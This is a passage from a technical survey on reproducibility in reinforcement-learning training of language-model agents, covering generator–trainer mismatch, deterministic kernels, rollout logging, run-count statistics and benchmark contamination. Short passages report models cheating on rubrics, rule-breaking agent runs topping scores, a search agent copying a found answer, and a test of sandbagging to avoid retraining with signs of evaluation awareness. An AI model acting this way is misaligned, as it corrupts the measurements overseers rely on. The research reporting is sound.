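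Even with batch invariance, results can also change with the number of GPUs. A large model often runs on several GPUs that each calculate part of a sum, so using four instead of two changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with three batch sizes on one, two, four and eight GPUs. The 12 combinations gave 12 different replies to each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. With batch-invariant kernels, there were still 7.87 different replies per problem on average.

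### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Most reinforcement learning systems run the model in two programs. A generating engine such as SGLang or vLLM writes the episodes one token at a time. A training engine then recalculates the probability of every token to work out the update. Both use the same weights but divide their sums differently, so they get slightly different probabilities. The *training–inference mismatch* for token *a*ₜ is

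δₜ = log πtrain(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) − log πgen(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is everything that came before the token, and πtrain and πgen are the probabilities from the two engines. If the engines agree exactly, δₜ is zero. For a whole response, the trainer's probability is the generator's multiplied by *e* to the power of the sum of all the δₜ.

These differences don't mostly cancel out over a long response. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the generator chooses the tokens, and it more often chooses the ones that it rates higher than the trainer does. The average δ over the generator's choices can therefore never be positive. Suppose the generator gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the trainer gives them 58% and 42%. With natural logarithms, the average δ is 0.6 × log(0.58/0.60) + 0.4 × log(0.42/0.40), or about −0.0008.

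To illustrate how such a small bias builds up, suppose δ is −0.0022 for half of the tokens and +0.0018 for the other half, in random order. The average is −0.0002, one tenth of the typical size of δ.

| Tokens in the response | Total bias | Typical size of the random part | Trainer's probability as a share of the generator's (bias only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 0.06 | 82% |
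| 10,000 | −2 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 20,000 | −4 | 0.28 | 2% |

The bias grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random part grows only with its square root. After 20,000 tokens, the trainer is learning from a response to which it assigns less than one fiftieth of the probability that the generator did. The assumed bias is realistic. Zhu and colleagues found that bias made up 7–10% of the average mismatch during normal training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. This share had reached 51% by the time training began to collapse.

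In that experiment, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300 in the run with unmodified engines. A run with Unimatch, which Zhu and colleagues built to remove the mismatch, finished at 36.7%. A common correction, which weights each token based on its mismatch, delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. Applying four corrections together, starting from step 200 of the unmodified run, prevented the collapse but made each step 35–47% slower.

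Each of these conditions ran only once, with a training recipe that other researchers had already found unstable. Two observations still support the explanation. The mismatch began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the score fell. Xin and colleagues, whose recipe was also known to collapse, saw a similar collapse in a much smaller model, where the reward dropped from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard engines but reached 0.843 with matching ones.

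Other experiments found milder effects. In Thinking Machines Lab's training test, the reward collapsed without a correction, but a simple correction prevented this. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, removed the mismatch for 50 steps and saw no meaningful gain in reward. This is consistent with the collapse in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the runs were also nearly the same for the first 120 steps. A short test therefore cannot show that the mismatch is harmless in a long run. A group whose training collapses should check for the mismatch before blaming the environment's reward.

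### What each remedy guarantees

The simplest remedy is to turn on the inference engine's deterministic mode. SGLang's mode made generation 34.35% slower on average when LMSYS introduced it. LMSYS then made two complete training runs of Qwen3-8B identical by also changing the trainer. It switched to an older attention kernel with a deterministic update, made the GPUs combine their results the same way every time, and turned on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms.

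vLLM has a similar mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta. Users of SGLang's mode should give every request the same type of sampling. Xin and colleagues found that its seeded replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different type.

verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation of a library for training language models, puts the usual loss of throughput at 10–30% if no separate model scores the responses. It recommends the setting only for debugging, regression tests and research. The setting also works only when the model gives a single reply per episode, which rules out agents that use tools over many turns.

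Matching the two engines takes more work. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which the trainer, TorchTitan, used vLLM's kernels to calculate probabilities. The two engines' probabilities matched bit for bit, but the run took 2.4 times as long. IsoExec instead gives both engines a "contract" that lists every choice affecting the rounding, and compares hashes of the two copies. It also blocks runs with any GPU count for which no one has verified the result. Jiang measured 25% longer training steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

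Zhang and colleagues' kernels, called TBIK, give the same result regardless of the number of GPUs because they add numbers in a fixed tree. Each GPU adds up one branch and the GPUs then combine the branches, so the kernels add the same pairs whether one GPU does all the work or eight share it. With TBIK, all 12 combinations produced the same reply to each problem. Generation took 22–63% longer than with standard kernels.

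For its V4 models, DeepSeek wrote kernels that produce bit-for-bit identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference. Two of these kernels compute attention. One handles each sum on a single group of cores when the GPU is busy, and the other splits it across several groups when the GPU would otherwise be partly idle, but both add the numbers in the same order. In the training update, each group of cores stores its results separately, and a final step adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal.

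Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the engine switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that makes these choices and fixes the few values through which the batch can influence them. It had to fix six values for one model and nine for another.

With values tuned to the expected traffic, Detent's latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. The highest figures for the built-in modes come from overloaded servers, but in two comparisons where each system ran at a load it could handle, these modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. With values chosen for one type of traffic, Detent took up to 4.17 times as long on another. The values also affect the generated text,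 so they belong in the configuration file.

Unimatch lets each engine divide its work in any way and makes the order of addition irrelevant. Where possible, each GPU calculates complete results, which then only need to be placed side by side. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts the numbers to integers before adding them. Integer addition has no rounding, so 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1012 in any order. Training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with unmodified engines. Over 300 steps and 16.6 billion tokens, the two engines computed the same value for every probability.

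| Remedy | Same bits in different batches? | On different numbers of GPUs? | In generator and trainer? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Yes | No | Not by itself | 34% slower on average at launch |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Yes | No guarantee | Not by itself | 2.83–10.3 times standard latency in Detent's tests |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Yes | Not tested | Yes | 2.4 times standard run time |
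| IsoExec | Yes | Yes, for verified numbers | Yes | 25% longer steps |
| TBIK | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22–63% higher latency |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Minimal, according to DeepSeek |
| Detent | Yes | No | Yes, if the trainer uses the same kernels and values | 1.04–1.17 times standard latency |
| Unimatch | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.98–1.04 times standard step time |

The reported overheads come from different models, GPUs and workloads, and some cover only generation while others cover a whole training step. Detent's and Unimatch's figures therefore can't be used to rank them.

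Partial fixes remove little of the mismatch. When Zhu and colleagues put a single standard operation back into Unimatch, 93–98% of the original mismatch usually returned. Changing one number in one layer by the smallest possible amount still produced 69–91% of the original mismatch on the tokens that followed. A group that needs the two engines to agree should therefore test for identical bits rather than small differences.

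Even when the engines agree, a whole training run may not repeat exactly. Unimatch's guarantee covers the probabilities but not the training update, which still uses the standard version of the attention kernel that LMSYS had to replace. A group that wants identical final weights would also have to make the update deterministic. The second laboratory should also use the same GPU model as the first, since different GPU models can round the same operation differently.

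The built-in modes are enough for a group that only wants to test a finished model twice on its own servers. A long training run benefits more from engines that match, especially with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and can send it to a different part because of a tiny difference. There is less evidence for agents, because IsoExec, TBIK, Detent and Unimatch all used maths problems in their training tests, which didn't involve tool timing or episodes that last for hours.

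### Saved rollouts, checkpoints and logs

If repeating a training run exactly is impossible or too expensive, a group can record what happened during the run instead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) points out that the random numbers in a training run depend on how the machines schedule their work as well as on the seed. Recording the numbers themselves removes the need to reproduce that scheduling. The paper cites earlier work that exactly rebuilt six open-source models and one commercial model by combining recording and replay with changes to the software.

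For reinforcement learning, the most valuable record is the full set of rollouts. With these, another group can rescore every episode, look for reward hacking or repeat the training updates without running the environment. This also saves money, since *DORA* puts generation at 50–80% of the time for each training step. To support all of these uses, the record should include:

- the exact tokens, with the generator's probability for each and the version of the weights that produced it;
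- every tool result, and the time at which it arrived;
- the reward, and the version of the verifier that gave it;
- the episodes in each training batch, in order, and the episodes that the system discarded, with the reason;
- for hosted models, the model and server version that the provider reported.

The log needs the original tokens as well as the text, because converting the text back into tokens may split the words differently. LMSYS (2026) describes a server between the harness and the model that keeps the original tokens and records how an episode branches when a harness such as Claude Code starts subagents or shortens its context. The log should also include the verifier's version, which can change during a run. For example, Beam's developers updated their scoring rubrics whenever the model discovered a new way to cheat.

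Storage limits rarely prevent researchers from saving text rollouts. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the 16.6 billion tokens in Zhu and colleagues' run would take up about 133 GB. One copy of the 30-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 60 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the trainer's internal state adds more. A practical approach is therefore to save every rollout but only occasional checkpoints, with extra checkpoints around any sudden change in the reward. Each checkpoint should include the state of the optimiser and the random-number generators, or training cannot resume where it left off.

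Checkpoints also let researchers study one part of a run closely. Zhu and colleagues fed the same saved responses to checkpoints from step 100, when training was normal, and step 225, when the collapse was starting. They could then compare engines and settings at both points without repeating the 300 steps.

Replaying a run from its logs with a standard trainer produces slightly different updates, so the replay gradually drifts from the original run and has to start again from the next checkpoint. The saved episodes also show only what the original model did, not what it would have tried under a different reward.

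### The limits of an exact repeat

An agent can earn the same score every time by replaying memorised moves, so Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the Atari games. Sticky actions randomly repeat the agent's previous move. A researcher can still reproduce any episode exactly if the environment draws these repetitions from a seeded generator and logs the seed. Using a new seed for every episode prevents the agent from knowing in advance which moves will repeat. The final test needs seeds that the agent did not meet in training.

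Exact repeats help researchers find faults, but they are much less useful for measuring the effect of a new reward or training method. Even when the old and new versions start from the same seed, the first token that differs leads to different episodes and then to different weights. The gap between the two runs then reflects chance as well as the change being tested. Repeating both runs exactly would reproduce the same gap, so researchers have to train each version with several seeds.

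## Deciding how many runs a result needs

When one agent scores 52% and another 50%, the first may be better, or the gap may be due to chance. Repeating the experiment can show which, but only if the repeats include the steps where chance affected the result. For example, evaluating one trained model a hundred times doesn't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

### Three layers of chance

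Chance affects the results of an experiment on a training method in three ways. The tasks are a sample of those the group might have used, and another sample might have been easier. A trained model solves the same task on some attempts and fails on others. Training again with a new seed gives a different model, which may be better or worse across all the tasks.

Suppose a group trains *S* models with different seeds, and each model attempts the same *N* tasks *K* times. The variance of the average score is roughly

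Var(score) = σ²task / *N* + σ²train / *S* + σ²attempt / (*S* × *N* × *K*)

Here σ²task measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, σ²train how much the trained models differ in their true average scores, and σ²attempt how much the result on one task varies between attempts. A fuller formula would add a term for differences in which tasks each model is good at, and that term shrinks as *S* × *N* grows.

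The number of attempts, *K*, appears only in the last term, so repeating the evaluation cannot reduce the training term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that random variation between attempts is independent from task to task and averages out over many tasks, whereas a training seed affects the answers to all tasks together.

The table applies the formula to an invented evaluation with 100 tasks. The tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The trained models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Variances are in squared percentage points.

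| Design | Tasks | Training | Attempts | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 attempt per task | 8.3 | 4.0 | 16.7 | 5.4 points |
| 1 model, 10 attempts per task | 8.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 points |
| 1 model, 100 attempts per task | 8.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 points |
| 5 models, 2 attempts per task each | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 points |

Going from 10 attempts per model to 100 takes ten times as much evaluation and barely makes the result more certain. Testing five models with two attempts each takes the same amount of evaluation as testing one model with ten and gives a more certain result, but the group has to train four more models.

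The task term matters only if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond these particular tasks, as it usually is. Closely related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the shared passages. The same correction applies to an environment with many tasks from one code repository or one template. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are also unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89.

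### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, from February 2026, measured the attempt layer on its own. Three models were each tested in two harnesses and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, a group that ran the benchmark once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

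Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. Some variation remains at zero because numerical differences still change some tokens. The setting also changed what the benchmark measured, since DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question becomes right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. This removes the variation between attempts but can triple the variation between tasks.

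These standard deviations apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. At that size, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a σ²attempt of about 0.11, so a benchmark of 100 similar tasks would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Run-to-run variation also depends on the agent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra at low effort earned full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 tasks and in no runs on six, so only two tasks had mixed results. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model had mixed results on 16 of 32 coding scenarios over five runs.

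A group should therefore measure the spread of its own agent's scores on its own tasks. Wang recommends calculating the spread from the variation within each task rather than from the few total scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual tasks. This method doesn't work for training seeds, because each seed affects all the tasks at once.

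### At least one success, or all successes

An average success rate of 30% could mean that an agent always solves 30% of the tasks, or that it solves every task 30% of the time. Two further measures distinguish these cases. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If a task has *c* successes in *m* attempts, the estimates are

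pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

If an agent solved a task in 3 of 10 attempts, its pass@3 is 0.708 and its pass^3 is 0.008. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. All three fail in 35 of those choices, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120. All three succeed in one, so pass^3 is 1/120.

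| *k* | pass@*k* | pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0 |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is relevant to a user who can check each answer and try again, and pass^5 to a user who needs the agent to work every time without supervision. Alignment researchers can use pass@k to count misbehaviour. If a model cheats in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, most single attempts look honest, but a random three of the ten would include at least one case of cheating about 71% of the time.

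### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose two agents' true average scores differ by Δ, and the score of a single run has standard deviation σ for both. If each agent runs *n* times, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for *n* gives

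*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 16σ² / Δ²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point gap requires 16 × 2.25 / 4 = 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gap requires 36. These match the figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which also gives results for its smallest and largest standard deviations:

| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
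| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a 1-point gap at the middle value takes 36,000 attempts for the two agents together, or about 15 billion tokens at the study's average. The formula assumes that the group knows σ. A group that has to estimate it from the same nine runs should add about one more per agent, and a single run gives no estimate. More runs don't correct for a difference in configuration. If one agent had more memory than the other, as in Anthropic's experiment with resource limits, repeating the comparison would give a more precise measurement of a gap that still includes the effect of the extra memory.

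In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a single task: improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each program on a million flights that the agents never saw, measuring how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones (its AUC, or AUROC). Three agents with two models each made six pairings, and each pairing ran 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

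Comparisons based on three runs were therefore unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents on the same model by drawing three runs from each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. By the same 16σ²/Δ² rule, telling the most widely separated agents apart would take 39 runs each on one model and 113 on another. They chose these gaps after seeing the data, so a comparison planned in advance should use the smallest gap that would change a decision. RSIGym's ranking of research agents has the same problem because it uses one run per agent and benchmark.

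A few runs are still useful for getting one good program. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median AUC by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model. Checking for rule-breaking matters here because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Including those ten runs would also raise the standard deviation to 0.0133 and increase the number of runs needed by about half.

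Large gaps need far fewer repeats. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the best of eight agents averaged six points more than the runner-up and came first in all three rounds. Only agents with similar scores swapped places between rounds. *RecurSciBench* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, with one system's average score on scientific tasks rising from 0.5053 to 0.5090 after a round of self-improvement. The standard error of that difference is about 0.0068, so the gain could easily be chance.

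An average can also hide two distinct outcomes. In one task in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), progress depended on finding a new way to state the training objective, and the agent found it in two of four runs. For such a task, the share of runs in which the agent finds the key idea is more informative than the mean and standard deviation.

### Pairing: same tasks, same seeds

If two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck cancels out in the difference:

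Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance is positive if both agents tend to fail on the same tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, but the figures in it also give one half.)

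Suppose two agents, *A* and *B*, attempt 500 tasks once each. Both solve 220, only *A* solves 30, only *B* solves 50, and neither solves the remaining 200. *A* scores 50% and *B* scores 54%.

| | Treated as separate samples | Paired by task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 4-point gap | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting it | About 2,450 | About 780 |

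Pairing requires no extra runs if the group has kept the result for every task, and averaging over several attempts helps further. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result with neither method, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both.

But pairing by task does not reduce the nine runs in the earlier calculation, because every run there used the same 500 tasks and the standard deviation of 1.5 points already excludes differences in difficulty. That deviation reflects variation between attempts, and matching the agents' environments can remove only the part that comes from the environment. If a third of the variance comes from randomly generated starting calendars, giving both agents the same calendars, with new ones for each repeat, reduces the number of runs from nine to six for a 2-point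 gap and from 36 to 24 for a 1-point gap.

Matched seeds stop helping once the rollouts diverge, which happens early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, two rollouts of DeepSWE-preview on the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1, and at the 56th at temperature 0. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B to fix a bug in the web framework Django were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

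After rollouts diverge, the same seed may not produce the same events. If the environment draws a random number at every tool call, one extra call by one agent shifts all the later draws. A builder can keep some events the same across rollouts by giving each event its own seed, so that a simulated customer's third request doesn't depend on how many tools the agent has used. The model's choices will still vary. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 coding tasks at temperature zero. In six of the seven, between two and seven tasks changed from solved to unsolved, and about as many changed the other way. One task that only the new version solves is therefore very weak evidence of an improvement.

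Pairing training runs by seed has the same limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) found that total reward differed by up to 47% between paired reruns. It advises other groups to reproduce averages over seeds rather than individual training runs.

### How much training runs vary

Researchers knew about this problem before language-model agents existed. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) followed up Henderson and colleagues' warning by showing that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable, which led to recommendations to report intervals and use averages that are less sensitive to outliers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even with five seeds per set, two sets of runs of the same algorithm can look as if they came from different distributions.

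*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared three reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter language model agent. The runs were nearly identical, but they differed in which training step the team exported, and one had a different learning rate. Average scores differed by 1.6 points on the benchmarks used in development and by 2.0 points on the others. The team also tested one of the models twice, and its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks. Much of the variation on individual benchmarks therefore came from the evaluation.

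These runs help interpret another experiment in the same paper, which trained one model on each of eight data sources. On that experiment's benchmarks, the average scores of the three near-repeats have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so two single runs would need to differ by about 2.9 points for the difference to be significant. The best source led the next by 4.3 points, but the second to seventh sources were all within 2.3 points of one another, so their order is unreliable. The best source's lead is also uncertain, because with only three runs, a measured standard deviation of 1.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 6.7.

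In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) show what can go wrong in an alignment experiment. They used two different rewards to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when a decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They then measured this dependence by replacing some or all of the reasoning.

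| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Bonus for using the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

Each of the six results was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent treated the test examples as the sample. A group that trained only one model with the first reward could therefore have reported a significant effect in either direction. But a claim about a reward needs a sample of several training runs, and the averages for the two rewards differ by only about one standard error. If the observed spread is typical, detecting a difference of this size would take about 23 training runs per reward.

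Other studies found less variation relative to the effect. In *MLToolBench* (2026), standard deviations across three seeds per method were 0.6 to 1.0 points, while the methods differed by 21 points on familiar types of task and 5 on unfamiliar ones. In *DAGent* (2026), standard deviations were below 1.6 points and no single seed reversed the ranking of the two training methods. For effects this clear, three seeds are enough to establish which method is better. However, the *MLToolBench* runs all started from the same fine-tuned model, so their standard deviations exclude any variation from that earlier fine-tuning.

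To measure training variation, a group has to subtract the variance due to evaluation noise. If the scores of separately trained models have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and repeated tests of one model have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard deviation due to training is √(2.0² − 1.5²), or about 1.3 points. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) made this type of comparison for robot controllers. For one controller, the seeds differed no more than repeated tests would explain, but for another they differed more, mainly in whether the robot arm started to move.

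For a fixed set of tasks, the most efficient number of evaluation attempts per trained model is

√(σ²attempt / σ²train × cost of a training run / cost of an attempt)

The main run in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* used 48 training steps of 512 rollouts each, so it cost at least as much as 24,576 attempts. If σ²attempt is 0.11 and the standard deviation between training runs is 1 point, the formula gives about 5,200 attempts, or ten for each task in a 500-task benchmark. After that, another training run is a better use of the money than more attempts.

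### When a group can afford only one large run

Few groups can repeat a large training run. Raoof and colleagues restricted their reinforcement learning to 8-billion-parameter models because of the cost, and their main run still used 24 GPUs for 46 hours, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. If the standard deviation across training runs is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes four runs per method, or about 8,800 GPU-hours to compare two methods. Repeating runs like this is infeasible for the largest models, and some effects may appear only in those models.

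A single run can still support several useful claims:

| Claim | Does one training run support it? |
|---|---|
| "This model scores 46% on these tasks" | Yes, with an error bar from repeated attempts |
| "This model would score about 46% on similar tasks" | Yes, with a wider error bar that includes the choice of tasks |
| "This method can produce a model this good" | Yes, if fresh attempts confirm the score |
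| "This method usually produces better models than the old one" | Only if the gain is much larger than the likely variation between seeds |

Small-scale repeats help with the last claim. Suppose a group trains a small model with five seeds per method and finds a standard deviation of 1 point. It then trains one large model with each method, and the new method scores 6 points higher. That difference would be significant at the 5% level unless the standard deviation between large runs were at least 6 / (1.96 × √2), or about 2.2 points, which is more than twice the value for small runs. The group can publish this threshold and let readers judge whether such a spread is likely. If the new method had scored only 2 points higher, the threshold would be about 0.7, which is below the standard deviation already seen in small runs, so the large runs would not show which method is better.

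The small runs have to resemble the large one in length as well as in method, because short runs could miss a collapse that comes later in training. In Raoof and colleagues' main run, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 and later fell to about 0.13. The published model comes from before the collapse, so the agreement between the three near-repeats is little evidence of how longer training would go.

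Testing several checkpoints from the large run takes less compute than training with new seeds, but doesn't replace it. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified by averaging five consecutive checkpoints of each, which increased the gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging reduced the noise from individual attempts but not the variation between seeds, because each run's checkpoints all came from one seed.

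A group that has trained only one model can use another group's run as an independent repeat if both used the same environment version and configuration but different seeds. This works only if both groups publish their results whether or not they are favourable, because otherwise lucky runs will be over-represented among the published ones.

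## Deciding what to publish and what to keep hidden

Research groups can pool their training runs or check one another's only if they all have the same environment. But any task that researchers can download may end up in a model's training data, and an agent with web access may find the answer during the test. Builders have to decide what to share before the first release, because they can't take back files that others have copied.

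### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

Openness lets other groups repeat an experiment, train their own models in the environment and repair it. There is good evidence that outside groups do help with repairs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was repaired after dozens of reports from its users. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) describe a bug in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program. The bug gave a maths benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They worked with the developers to fix it, and the same solutions now score 100%.

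Outsiders can also check whether a model has trained on a test, if the training data and the test are both public. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Olmo's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error. Few companies allow such a check. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, 2024) found that only 9 of 30 language models came with enough published data to judge the overlap.

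Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo argue for secrecy because a score predicts how a model will do on new tasks only if the model and its developers have not seen the test. Yet they have also found many faults in public tests. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that their statistical search classed as many as one in twenty benchmark items as invalid. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content (questions, answers and scoring rules) and its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). They want the content private and the design public. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American university admission test. It keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

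Truong and colleagues also set out the two positions they reject. Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part favours insiders, and that builders can deal with contamination by adding new tasks. Stanford's HELM, which publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring scripts, comes close to this position. Advocates of full secrecy argue that repeatability matters less than a score that nobody can inflate. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, which use unpublished questions, are closer to this second position. Secrecy can also hide a conflict of interest. Scale AI prepares training data for AI companies, so its clients' training data may resemble its tests even if no question leaks, and outsiders can't compare the two.

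Most of the faults above were in the content, so publishing only the design would not have exposed them. For example, a description of what Terminal-Bench measures would not have shown that a verifier rejected correct solutions. A group that hides its tasks therefore needs an outsider to inspect them.

### Four ways that publication can spoil a test

Tasks can enter a model's training data word for word or as what Spiesberger and colleagues call "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently but need the same solution. Their study found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers normally filter their data by looking for shared strings of text. Applying all the filters the study tried removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6%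 of the MBPP ones. Many of these duplicates probably have nothing to do with the benchmark, since exercises such as writing a function to flatten a nested list are common, so hiding a task does not protect it if the web already has many similar ones.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web to answer medical questions. It distinguishes search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, pages that contain the question's text, and pages that contain both question and answer. In one example, the agent found the answer on a homework site, dropped its own reasoning and submitted that answer.

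Alignment tests face a further problem: a model may recognise a published scenario. Later models may train on papers describing a test in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced, and so know what the testers hope to see, even if no answers have leaked. This effect is hard to quantify, partly because measures of evaluation awareness disagree. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the evaluation group Apollo, which checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose to avoid being retrained or blocked. It did not, but 52% of the samples contained signs that it suspected an alignment test, against none in a comparison condition. Those figures don't show whether the model had read about such tests or worked it out on the spot.

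Finally, developers can tune a model to a type of task without seeing the test items. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and choose the better of two anonymous replies, so nobody can memorise the questions. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result.

### How much contamination raises scores

Suppose that a model would solve 40% of 100 tasks. Ten of the tasks then leak, and the model solves those at a rate of 90%. It now solves 36 of the other 90 and 9 of the leaked 10, for a score of 45%. In general,

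inflation = *f* × (*q* − *p*)

where *f* is the share of tasks that leaked, *q* the success rate on them and *p* the rate without the leak. A model that would have solved 80% gains only one point from the same leak. Leaks therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong models. If only the first model had seen the ten tasks, it would also overtake a rival with an honest 43%.

Measured effects vary widely. One study in the table, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026), followed leaked tasks through several stages of training.

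| Study | What leaked | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
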